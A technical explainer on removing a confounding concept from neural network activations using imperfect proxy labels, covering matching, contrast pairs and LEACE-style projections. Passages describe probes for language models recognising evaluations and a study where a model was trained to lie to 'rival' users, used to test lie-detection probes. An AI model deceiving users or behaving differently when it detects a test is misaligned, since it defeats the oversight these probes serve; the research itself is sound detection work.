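# Removing a concept direction from neural network representations using imperfect proxy labels

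## The problem: two entangled concepts and unreliable labels for one of them

Concept removal techniques remove information about one concept from a neural network's internal representations while changing everything else as little as possible. Researchers use them when a learned direction for one concept also tracks another. For instance, a direction meant to show whether a prompt comes from a test may also respond to the layout of exam questions. Removing the unwanted concept requires examples labeled for it, and the labels that are easiest to get contain mistakes. How much harm these mistakes do depends on the kind of mistake and the removal method.

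### Activations, probes and difference-of-means directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called the *activation*, written x. We can treat x as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in a language model. Much research on the inside of networks assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that a text about sport lies further along a direction for sport than a text about cooking does, but a network may encode some concepts in other ways.

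A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation by a weight, add up the products and predict "present" when the sum passes a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes to study what each layer contributes. A Google team has since added them to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

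The weights of a linear probe form a vector, which defines a direction. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit them, searches for the weights that best predict the labels. The *difference-of-means direction* is simpler and needs no search. It is the average activation of the examples that have the concept minus the average activation of those that lack it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed such directions for the truth of simple statements in the LLaMA-2 language models. These directions classified statements about as well as those from logistic regression, and altering activations along them had more effect on the models' outputs. Researchers also add these vectors to activations while a model is writing, which is called *steering*, and anything else mixed into the direction then affects the text too.

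### How a direction picks up a second concept

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) give a visual example in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. They computed a direction for age from pairs of image descriptions. When the old people in the descriptions were mostly men and the young people mostly women, moving along the age direction also changed the sex of the person in the picture.

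A small model shows where this comes from. Let y be the *target concept*, which the direction ought to track, and z the *confounding concept*, which it ought not to track. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Suppose that every activation is a sum:

x = y·v_y + z·v_z + noise

Here v_y and v_z are the vectors that the two concepts contribute, and the noise averages to zero whatever the values of y and z. Among examples with y = 1, the mean activation is v_y plus v_z times the share of those examples that have z. Among examples with y = 0, only the v_z part remains, times the share of z in that group. Subtracting gives

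difference of means for y = v_y + [P(z=1 | y=1) − P(z=1 | y=0)]·v_z

The bracketed term is zero only if z is equally common in both groups. Otherwise, if z is left out of a regression of x on y, the coefficient on y includes part of the effect of z. This is omitted-variable bias, which *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies in neural networks.

In the example used in all the following sections, y and z are each 1 half of the time and agree on 90% of examples. The bracket is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is also the correlation between y and z, so the learned direction is v_y + 0.8·v_z. Where angles matter, we assume that v_y and v_z are perpendicular unit vectors, which puts the learned direction about 39 degrees away from v_y. Similarly, the difference of means for z is v_z + 0.8·v_y, so a direction learned for the confounding concept also contains much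 of the target concept.

Correlations of this size occur in real data. In two of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the truth of a statement correlated at 0.85 and 0.95 with the log probability that a LLaMA-2 model assigned to it. The correlations were negative in the negated versions of those datasets. Whether a statement is true also correlates with whether people believe it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "entangled" in a different sense, for concepts whose directions in the network are not perpendicular, so that moving along one also moves along the other. In the running example, v_y and v_z are perpendicular, and all of the contamination comes from the dependence between y and z in the sample. Conversely, if y and z were independent in the sample, the difference of means would equal v_y exactly, no matter how close v_y and v_z were.

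More data of the same kind does not help, because the bracket describes the population the examples come from. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that a direction can be very stable and still depend on the prompts used to build it. He built directions for "this is an evaluation" in ten language models by wrapping the same tasks in different wordings. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37.

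A probe fitted to predict y does somewhat better than the difference of means, because it can ignore z if the representation encodes y clearly enough. One such probe is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, this reduces the weight on v_z relative to v_y from 0.8 to 0.8·σ²/(σ² + 0.09), where 0.09 is the variance of z given y. The contamination is therefore small when there is little noise and returns to nearly 0.8 when there is a lot. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested probes using generated sentences with a controlled correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter. The probes for each concept held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and degraded beyond it. The correlation in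 the running example is well above 0.5.

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has learned the intended concept. In the running example, a probe that detected z perfectly and ignored y would still predict y correctly 90% of the time. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts using no images of the concept, only images that an ordinary probe had mistaken for it. These probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary ones.

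Safety tests lose much of their value if language models behave differently when they recognise a test, so several groups have trained probes to detect that recognition. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe trained in the standard way can detect almost nothing except format. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. It flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the requests. But when she had another model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe flagged 94.5% of them. The experiment covers one model and doesn't establish whether that model represents being tested at all.

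### Where labels for the confounding concept come from

To address z, a researcher needs to know which examples have it. A *gold label* is one the researcher is prepared to treat as correct. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, link gold labels to the procedure a researcher would use with unlimited time and money. For text, this usually means having an expert read every item carefully, so gold labels are scarce. A *proxy label* is a substitute that is available but may be wrong.

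Proxy labels can come from paid raters, who can judge thousands of items, though less attentively. They can also come from keyword rules, which count words from a fixed list, as business researchers do to measure the optimism of a company report. A classifier trained on someone else's labelled data can score any new text. Researchers increasingly use language models, which need only a written instruction. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices of wording and model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also warn that a language model given a vague definition tends to rely on surface features such as fluency.

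### Unrelated and related errors

Call the proxy label p. Its errors are *unrelated* if, once the true value of z is known, p is independent of the activation and of the target:

P(p | z, x, y) = P(p | z)

Epidemiologists call the same idea non-differential error. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* applies it to records of patients' exposure to a risk, where the chance that a record is wrong must not depend on whether the patient fell ill. A rater who presses the wrong key on one item in five, whatever the item, makes unrelated errors. Missing z when it is present and reporting it when it is absent need not be equally common, so a proxy that often does the first and rarely the second can still satisfy the definition.

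*Related* errors, which statisticians call differential, depend on the activation or the target even when z is known. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reports such errors in Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. Compared with human judgements on 448,000 comments from news sites, Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic disproportionately often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Using these labels to remove toxicity from a network would also remove some of the network's information about race and ethnicity.

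Errors that are usually called random can still depend on x. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) counts mistakes due to ambiguous text as random because they push the labels in no consistent direction. But an ambiguous text probably produces a different activation from a clear one, and then the error depends on x. Errors completely unrelated to x are probably rare outside simulations, so in practice we need to know how far a given set of labels departs from that case. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this. As Camuffo and colleagues point out, drawing on Ludwig and colleagues, a language model that is right 95% of the time can still bias an analysis by any amount if its mistakes are correlated with the variables under study. Checking for such a correlation requires some gold labels.

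Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) showed the geometric difference in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* by deliberately corrupting training sets. When they swapped the "with" and "without" labels on randomly chosen pairs of examples, the difference of means became much shorter but its direction hardly changed. When they replaced some pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the direction turned towards that behaviour. Their labels were for the target, but the same geometry applies here.

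### The labels of the running example

In the running example, the labels for y are correct, but the proxy for z randomly flips the true value 20% of the time. The expected counts for 1,000 examples are:

| y | z | Examples | Proxy label 1 | Proxy label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 360 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 90 | 360 |

Two numbers sum up the quality of this proxy, and later sections use both. The *shrinkage factor* c is 1 minus the two flip rates, the rate at which a true 0 becomes a 1 and the rate at which a true 1 becomes a 0:

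c = 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6

The proxy label p is 1 for 20% of examples without z and 80% of examples with z, a difference of 0.6. If the label's errors are unrelated to another variable, replacing z with p multiplies the covariance with that variable by 0.6. In the table, the covariance of z with the target y is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, and that of p with y is 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12. The same shrinkage occurs in epidemiology when an exposure is misrecorded. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* warns that this usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

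The other number is R², the squared correlation between p and z. It gives the share of the variance of z that the label accounts for. Someone who sees a label of 1 should put the chance of z at 0.8, and someone who sees a 0 should put it at 0.2. These guesses have a variance of 0.09, while z itself has a variance of 0.25:

R² = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

Labels that are right four times in five leave 64% of the variance unexplained. R² equals c² in this example because p and z each equal 1 in half of the examples. In general, R² = c²·Var(z)/Var(p). If only one example in ten had z = 1, the same flip rates would give c = 0.6, but R² would fall to about 0.17.

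### Three ways to intervene

A researcher with such labels can build a training set in which z is equally common with and without the target, so that the bracket in the formula above disappears. Devbunova did this for format when training a second probe, which flagged only 7.2% of the reformatted user requests. Another option is to use the labels once to estimate the direction along which z varies, then remove that direction from every activation with a fixed linear map. If done thoroughly enough, this achieves *linear erasure*, meaning that no linear classifier can predict z better than a constant guess. A third option is to subtract from each activation the part that its own proxy label or score predicts.

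The same labels can work well for one of these methods and badly for another. A projection uses the labels only through an average over the whole data set. Unrelated errors shrink that average by c but don't change its direction, so the projection still removes the same direction. Subtraction applies each label to its own example. One label in five is wrong, and these errors don't average out, so the low R² matters. Related errors can change the direction that the projection estimates, which removes much of its advantage.

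## Matched training sets

Matching first balances z across the two target groups, so the difference of their means is v_y. The researcher doesn't have to locate z inside the network, so the method works whether or not the network represents z along a single direction. But it does require knowing which examples have z, or writing each example to have or lack it.

### Subsampling and reweighting

The simplest method, subsampling, sorts the examples into the four combinations of y and z, called cells, and discards examples until the cells are the same size. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines it as drawing a random subset of each cell, as large as the smallest cell, and pooling the subsets. In the running example the cells hold 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples, so subsampling keeps 50 from each. If the labels are correct, half of each target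 group then has z, and the bracket in the formula for the difference of means is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Matching discards 800 of the 1,000 examples. The difference of means now compares two groups of 100 instead of 500, so the variance of its noise is five times as large. Repeating the draw makes the result depend less on which examples were kept. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* does this kind of balancing by repeating a brain-imaging analysis on 100 random subsets of trials.

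Reweighting keeps every example and counts the rare ones for more. An example in cell (y, z) gets the weight

w(y, z) = P(y)·P(z) / P(y, z)

The numerator is the share of the data the cell would have if y and z were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. In the running example, the weight is 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 where y and z agree and 0.25/0.05 = 5 where they differ. If m(y, z) is the mean activation of a cell, the reweighted difference of means is

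½·[m(1,1) − m(0,1)] + ½·[m(1,0) − m(0,0)]

The first bracket compares examples that all have z, and the second compares examples that all lack it, so z cancels in both. The noise variance is about 2.8 times that of the full data set. This is lower than with subsampling, but still high because two of the four means are computed from only 50 examples each.

For a trained probe, the weights multiply the loss, which is the penalty for each wrong or uncertain prediction. This works less reliably. In a toy example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), subsampling made a classifier rely on the intended feature, but reweighting did so only when training stopped early. With further training, accuracy in the worst cell fell. This is probably because a classifier with enough dimensions can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every cell,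 so multiplying part of it by five changes little. A linear probe with several thousand parameters can fit 1,000 examples this way unless something, such as a penalty on large parameters, prevents it.

Balancing can also distort a classifier's measured accuracy. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people without relying on brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. They discarded participants until the correlation was no longer statistically significant, losing 46% of the sample for one type of scan and 40% for another. Accuracy rose in many of their analyses, although it should have fallen because brain size was no longer a useful clue.

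To find out why, Snoek and colleagues simulated data and tested the classifier on the discarded examples. It got 75% of those wrong, compared with 20% of the examples kept, so the balancing had removed mostly difficult cases. They chose this data set out of 1,000 because it showed the effect most strongly, so the percentages are a poor guide to its usual size. In the real scans, the classifier was also right more often about the participants they had kept. In the version published in *NeuroImage* (2019), they favour regressing the confound out within each round of testing, a form of subtraction.

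Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, creates a further difficulty because a data set can be balanced as a whole while its parts are not. If the test part happens to contain too many examples with both y and z, the training part contains too few, and the classifier learns an association that is reversed in the test part. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, found that combining traditional balanced designs with cross-validation can explain both inflated accuracies and accuracies below chance. They recommend running the same analysis on the design variables, on control data and on simulated data. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this check to predictions of binge drinking, including by testing whether sex and recruitment site can still predict drinking after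 the correction.

### An unbalanced set and its effect on steering

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how topic imbalance in the training set affects the text a model writes under steering. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example prompts into five topics by clustering their activations. They built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 by combining ratings for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English.

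| Direction | Training set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Balanced | 0.565 |
| Mean difference | Topic-skewed | 0.306 |
| Mean difference, topic projected out with true labels | Topic-skewed | 0.583 |
| Mean difference, label-free projection | Topic-skewed | 0.543 |

The mean difference is the average activation for one concept minus the average of all the concepts' means. The skew cut the mean difference's score by 46%. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it had become mostly a topic vector.

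Xenos and colleagues propose the label-free projection. It searches for directions along which activations spread widely around the common centre for the target concept but not for the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along those directions. It needs labels for the other concepts but not for the topic. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and kept 88% of the score it had on the balanced set.

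With correct labels, a balanced set and a projection gave similar results. The projection's small advantage may be noise, or it may be because the "balanced" set had natural topic proportions rather than equal ones. The experiment also favors projection, because the topics came from clustering activations and so were already easy to separate in activation space. A confounding concept that people define, such as whether a claim is widely believed, may not be as easy to separate.

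### Cells with no examples

If y and z agree on every example, two of the four cells are empty. Subsampling to the size of the smallest cell then leaves no examples, and the reweighting formula divides by zero. The difference of means is v_y + v_z whether the researcher wants to find y or z, and more data of the same kind does not change this.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes on every trial so that a probe can't just read off the letter the model is about to write.

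Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit using only ally trials, where the true bit always equals the prescribed answer. The labels for the two are then identical, so training on either gives the same probe. On rival trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe can't predict both correctly.

Jayabahu scored the probes on rival trials by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the trials backwards scores 0. The main test used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the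 same activations.

The mixed probe shows that a linear probe could still read the true bit, so the score of 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. That score is what one would expect from a probe that had learned the prescribed answer. Flipping the sign of the ally probe would also have fixed its ranking on rival trials, but the mixed probe is not just a flipped ally probe, since the two directions had cosines between 0.53 and 0.59 in four of the reward-trained models.

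Empty cells do not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. For these models, the probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth, although the training labels were aliased in the same way. What the probe tracks outside its training data depends on the network and cannot be determined from the ally trials.

A second experiment supports this point with one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 15 wordings of its instructions for dealing with rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials of one reference wording, then froze it and applied it to the other 14, where it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified held-out ally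 trials perfectly. But freezing a probe is not always safer. When Jayabahu applied mixed-fitted directions from the stated-bit game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

Jayabahu describes limits to the comparison between ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes. Mixed fitting used about 700 examples and ally fitting about 350, and no run gave both the same number. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from filling the empty cells. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

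When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but Jayabahu failed to train a model that reliably lied to rivals in this version. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which people monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

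A nearly empty cell is a smaller problem, because a researcher can fill it by collecting more data. According to Jayabahu, if two labels agree on a share a of trials, getting n disagreements takes at least about n/(1 − a) trials. For 25 disagreements, that means 250 trials at the running example's 90% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%.

### Matching on the proxy label

The discussion so far assumes correct labels for the confounding concept z. More commonly, only some examples have labels for z. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) handles this case by estimating pseudo-labels for the rest. These pseudo-labels are proxy labels, and balancing a training set on proxy labels leaves much of the imbalance in z.

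In the running example, sorting by y and the proxy p gives cells of 370, 130, 130 and 370. Subsampling keeps 130 from each, a total of 520 examples, which looks like an improvement on the 200 that correct labels leave. To see what has happened to z, apply Bayes' rule within the examples that have the target. Before we look at the label, the chance of z there is 0.9. The label is right with probability 0.8, so

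P(z=1 | y=1, p=1) = (0.9·0.8) / (0.9·0.8 + 0.1·0.2) = 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973

P(z=1 | y=1, p=0) = (0.9·0.2) / (0.9·0.2 + 0.1·0.8) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.692

More than two-thirds of the examples in the cell meant for y without z actually contain both, because the proxy label wrongly marks z as absent.

After balancing, each of these cells supplies half of the examples with the target, so the share with z is (0.973 + 0.692)/2 ≈ 0.833. By symmetry, the share among examples without the target is 0.167. Balancing reduces the gap in z only from 0.80 to 0.665. The learned direction is v_y + 0.665·v_z, about 34 degrees from v_y, compared with 39 degrees before. Reweighting on p gives the same result because it balances the same cells. Checking the balance with the proxy would show a gap of zero.

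For any flip rate e that is the same in both directions, and with π standing for P(z=1 | y=1), the same steps give

gap after = gap before × e(1−e) / [e(1−e) + (1−2e)²·π(1−π)]

This holds when y and z are each present in half of the examples, as they are here. The numerator is the variance that errors add to the label, and the denominator is the label's total variance among examples with the same value of y. The fraction of the gap that survives is therefore the share of that variance due to errors. In the running example, this is 0.16/0.1924, or 83%.

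| y and z agree on | Gap before | Gap after, 20% flips | Gap after, 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of examples | 0.40 | 0.272 | 0.087 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.665 | 0.316 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.919 | 0.720 |

A label that is right 95% of the time still leaves a gap of 0.316 in the running example and puts the learned direction about 18 degrees from v_y. The table also shows that balancing works less well when y and z are strongly correlated. As they agree more often, z varies less within each target group, so π(1−π) shrinks towards zero while the label's error rate stays the same. Balancing favours examples that seem to break the correlation, and a growing share of these are labelling mistakes. At 98% agreement and with 20% of labels flipped, balancing removes only about 4% of the gap.

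These figures are for unrelated errors. Related errors can also introduce a new correlation. Suppose a keyword rule misses z mainly in short texts. Among examples with the target, those marked as lacking z are then mostly short texts that do contain it. Balancing raises their share of the target group from 26% to 50%, while very few such texts appear in the other group. The learned direction then tracks length as well, even if length was unrelated to the target in the original data.

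### Pairs that hold the confounding concept fixed

Writing the examples to order avoids the need to label them. In a *minimal pair*, or contrast pair, two texts differ in the target concept and in nothing else. Subtracting the activations of one pair gives

x⁺ − x⁻ = v_y + (z⁺ − z⁻)·v_z + noise

If both texts have z, or both lack it, the middle term is zero. This holds however common z is across the pairs, and the researcher doesn't need to know which pairs have it. Anything else the two texts share, such as their topic, cancels in the same way.

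Ekin and Gandelsman used this approach to fix the age direction that had also changed people's sex. They instructed a language model to write balanced pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person". They also averaged the network's representation over only the words in each description that name the concept. In their example images, the new direction changes age with less effect on sex.

This method requires someone to write such pairs. Swapping "young" for "old" is easy, but it is hard to make a true statement false while keeping it equally believable. A language model can write thousands of pairs, but it may not keep z fixed in all of them. Occasional lapses still do much less harm than matching on a poor label. If the version with the target gains z in one pair in ten and never loses it, the average difference is v_y + 0.1·v_z, whereas balancing on the proxy gives a v_z term of 0.665·v_z.

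A larger risk is that the edit also consistently changes some other feature w that nobody thought about. The average difference then also contains v_w times the average change in w, and adding more pairs with the same kind of edit won't reduce that term. This is why Noël's evaluation directions depended on the wording around the shared tasks, which didn't cancel as the tasks themselves did.

Pairs for lie detection have a similar weakness. Researchers often build them by giving a model the same question with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive, which changes the instruction along with the behaviour. Jayabahu shows that the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree at the rate

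½·[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction when the game calls for a lie. Gemma-2-9B and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters obeyed the standard instructions every time, so the rate was 1 and the cells that would separate an instruction from a lie were empty. Llama-3.1-8B was less obedient. It lied on 12% of such trials under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one, which gives a rate of about 0.79 and leaves some examples that tell the two labels apart.

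As a control, Jayabahu inserted responses that gave no value for the bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test trials shared episodes with the training trials, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the episodes and the wordings were new. A probe trained on such pairs can therefore score well without detecting lies. Writing the pairs in several ways helps only to the extent that the edits have different side effects, because averaging does not remove a side effect they all share.

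## Projecting a concept out of the activations

Projection applies a linear map to the activations instead of changing the training examples, as matching does. Once fitted, the map also works on new examples that have no label. We assume for now that every label for z is correct. The researcher still has to decide what the map should achieve, because "orthogonal to z" has three different meanings.

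### Three meanings of "orthogonal to a concept"

A direction w gives each activation x a score, w·x. Some people call w orthogonal to a concept z when w is at a right angle to the weights of a probe for z. Others call it orthogonal when the score has zero covariance with z. Since Cov(w·x, z) = w·Cov(x, z), this means w·s = 0, where s = Cov(x, z) is the *concept covariance*. The strictest definition requires the score to be statistically independent of z, so that it has the same distribution whether or not z is present.

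Independence implies zero covariance, but a right angle to a probe implies neither. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a two-dimensional data set that we can use to show this. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. The concept z is also +1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and z. This produces four equally common points:

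| Activation | z | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The second coordinate minus the first equals z, so a perfect probe has weights (−1, 1). The direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to those weights, but the score along it still has a correlation of about 0.45 with z. Projecting the probe's direction out of the data gives the points in the last column. A new linear probe that predicts +1 only when the coordinates exceed 1 still classifies three of the four points correctly. Iterative nullspace projection aims to remove this remaining information by repeatedly training a new probe and projecting out its direction.

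When z changes from −1 to +1, only the second coordinate changes, so the concept moves activations along (0, 1), which is also the direction of s. The probe's weights point in a different direction because the second coordinate mixes z with the first coordinate. The first coordinate carries no information about z, but the probe can use it to cancel the unwanted part of the second.

A probe fitted by least squares has weights Σ⁻¹s, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so multiplying the weights by Σ recovers s. The weights and s are parallel only in special cases, such as when all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Marks and Tegmark illustrate the same effect for logistic regression, whose weights can tilt away from the direction of truth when another feature is at an oblique angle to it. This may be why altering activations along the difference of means,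 which is parallel to s, had more effect in their experiments than altering them along the logistic regression weights.

A score can have zero covariance with a concept z and still contain information about it. Suppose the score is 0 when z is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when z is present. Its covariance with z is zero, but its square shows exactly whether z is present.

### When linear erasure holds

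Belrose and colleagues proved that zero covariance between the activations and the class labels is necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, meaning that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The covariance is zero exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The theorem applies to convex losses, for which the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic regression loss are both convex.

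For a two-valued concept, the link between means and covariance is

s = P(z=1)·P(z=0)·(mean of x with z − mean of x without z)

so s is zero exactly when the two means are equal. Suppose they are. By convexity, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. Both classes have the same mean, so the predictor gives the same answer at both, and a constant guess could have given that answer too.

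For the converse, suppose that no logistic probe beats a constant guess. The best constant guess is p = P(z=1), and at this optimum the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero. That derivative is

E[(p − z)·x] = p·E[x] − E[z·x] = −Cov(x, z)

so s must be zero.

After a linear map P, the covariance with z becomes Cov(Px, z) = P·s. The map therefore achieves linear erasure exactly when P·s = 0. A projection that removes only one dimension must then have the form

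P = I − s·gᵀ/(gᵀs)

for some vector g. It uses the weights g to read a number off the activation, measured from its mean, and subtracts a matching amount along s. The condition leaves g free, and the main methods choose it differently.

### SAL, LEACE and RLACE

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an orthogonal projection, so g = s. SAL finds the directions in which activations covary most with the concept and removes the top k. For a concept with several values, s becomes a matrix with one column per value. Belrose and colleagues show that SAL achieves linear erasure if k equals the rank of this matrix, which is 1 for a two-valued concept.

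Shao and colleagues tested SAL on GloVe word embeddings, using 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. Removing one direction did not change this, but removing two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. One direction should have been enough, but it wasn't, possibly because the embeddings were not centred on their mean, in which case the leading direction would mostly reflect the average word. Scores on four word similarity tests stayed the same or rose slightly, but nonlinear classifiers could still detect gender.

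LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the map that changes the activations least. To derive it, write P = I − R and let r be row i of R. The mean squared change to entry i of the activation is rᵀΣr, and erasure requires r·s = s_i, where s_i is entry i of s. Minimising the change under this condition makes r proportional to Σ⁻¹s, and the condition then fixes its length:

r = s_i·Σ⁻¹s/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

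Stacking the rows gives the whole map:

P = I − s·sᵀΣ⁻¹/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

LEACE is the general form with g = Σ⁻¹s, the weights of the least-squares probe. It therefore measures z with the probe's weights but subtracts along the direction in which z moves the activations. A variant that uses each example's own label can make smaller edits.

In the two-dimensional example, SAL sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which reduces that distance to 1. Both remove all information about z, but LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates to reconstruct part of what SAL discards.

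Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and SAL by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the maps from the first layer to the last, because an edit to one layer changes the activations in the next. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. A predictor based only on token frequency would have had a loss of 2.90. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Both methods erase the same linear information, so the extra loss with SAL probably comes from damage to other features. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

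LEACE's projection is usually oblique, so it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some models the activations grew without limit after repeated edits, so Belrose and colleagues blended the LEACE map with the SAL map wherever the total variance increased. Any weighted average of the two maps still satisfies P·s = 0.

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) trains a linear classifier to lower its loss on z and an orthogonal projection to raise that loss. At the solution, the classifier does no better than chance. Except in some special cases, however, RLACE has to search for the solution by gradient steps, and its guarantee depends on how close it gets to that solution. In a test by Belrose and colleagues, only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about 100 times as long.

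That test used short professional biographies represented by BERT, an older language model, with gender as the concept to remove. It also covered a later task, predicting each person's profession, where erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap for each profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

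### What erasure takes from the target

Removing z also removes part of anything correlated with it, which is the *collateral loss*. In the running example, y and z each have a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.20, so

s = 0.20·v_y + 0.25·v_z

Projecting out s therefore removes some of the target signal, even though v_y and v_z are perpendicular.

If we ignore the noise, a score that combines y and z has zero covariance with z only if it is a multiple of y − 0.8·z, the residual of y after subtracting its best linear prediction from z. Every projection that removes only s leaves only this residual in the plane of v_y and v_z. The residual's correlation with y is 0.6, compared with 1 for a score along v_y before the projection.

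Linear erasure doesn't always prevent accurate predictions of z either. The quantity y − 0.8·z is 1 or 0.2 when the target is present and 0 or −0.8 when it is absent, so a threshold of 0.1 recovers y perfectly. Since y and z agree on 90% of examples, the same threshold predicts z with 90% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A logistic probe trained to predict z would learn to output a constant, but one trained to predict y could learn the threshold. Noise makes this harder, because the two most common values are only 0.2 apart.

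Something similar may have happened with the biographies. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gender gap rose from 0.084 to 0.158.

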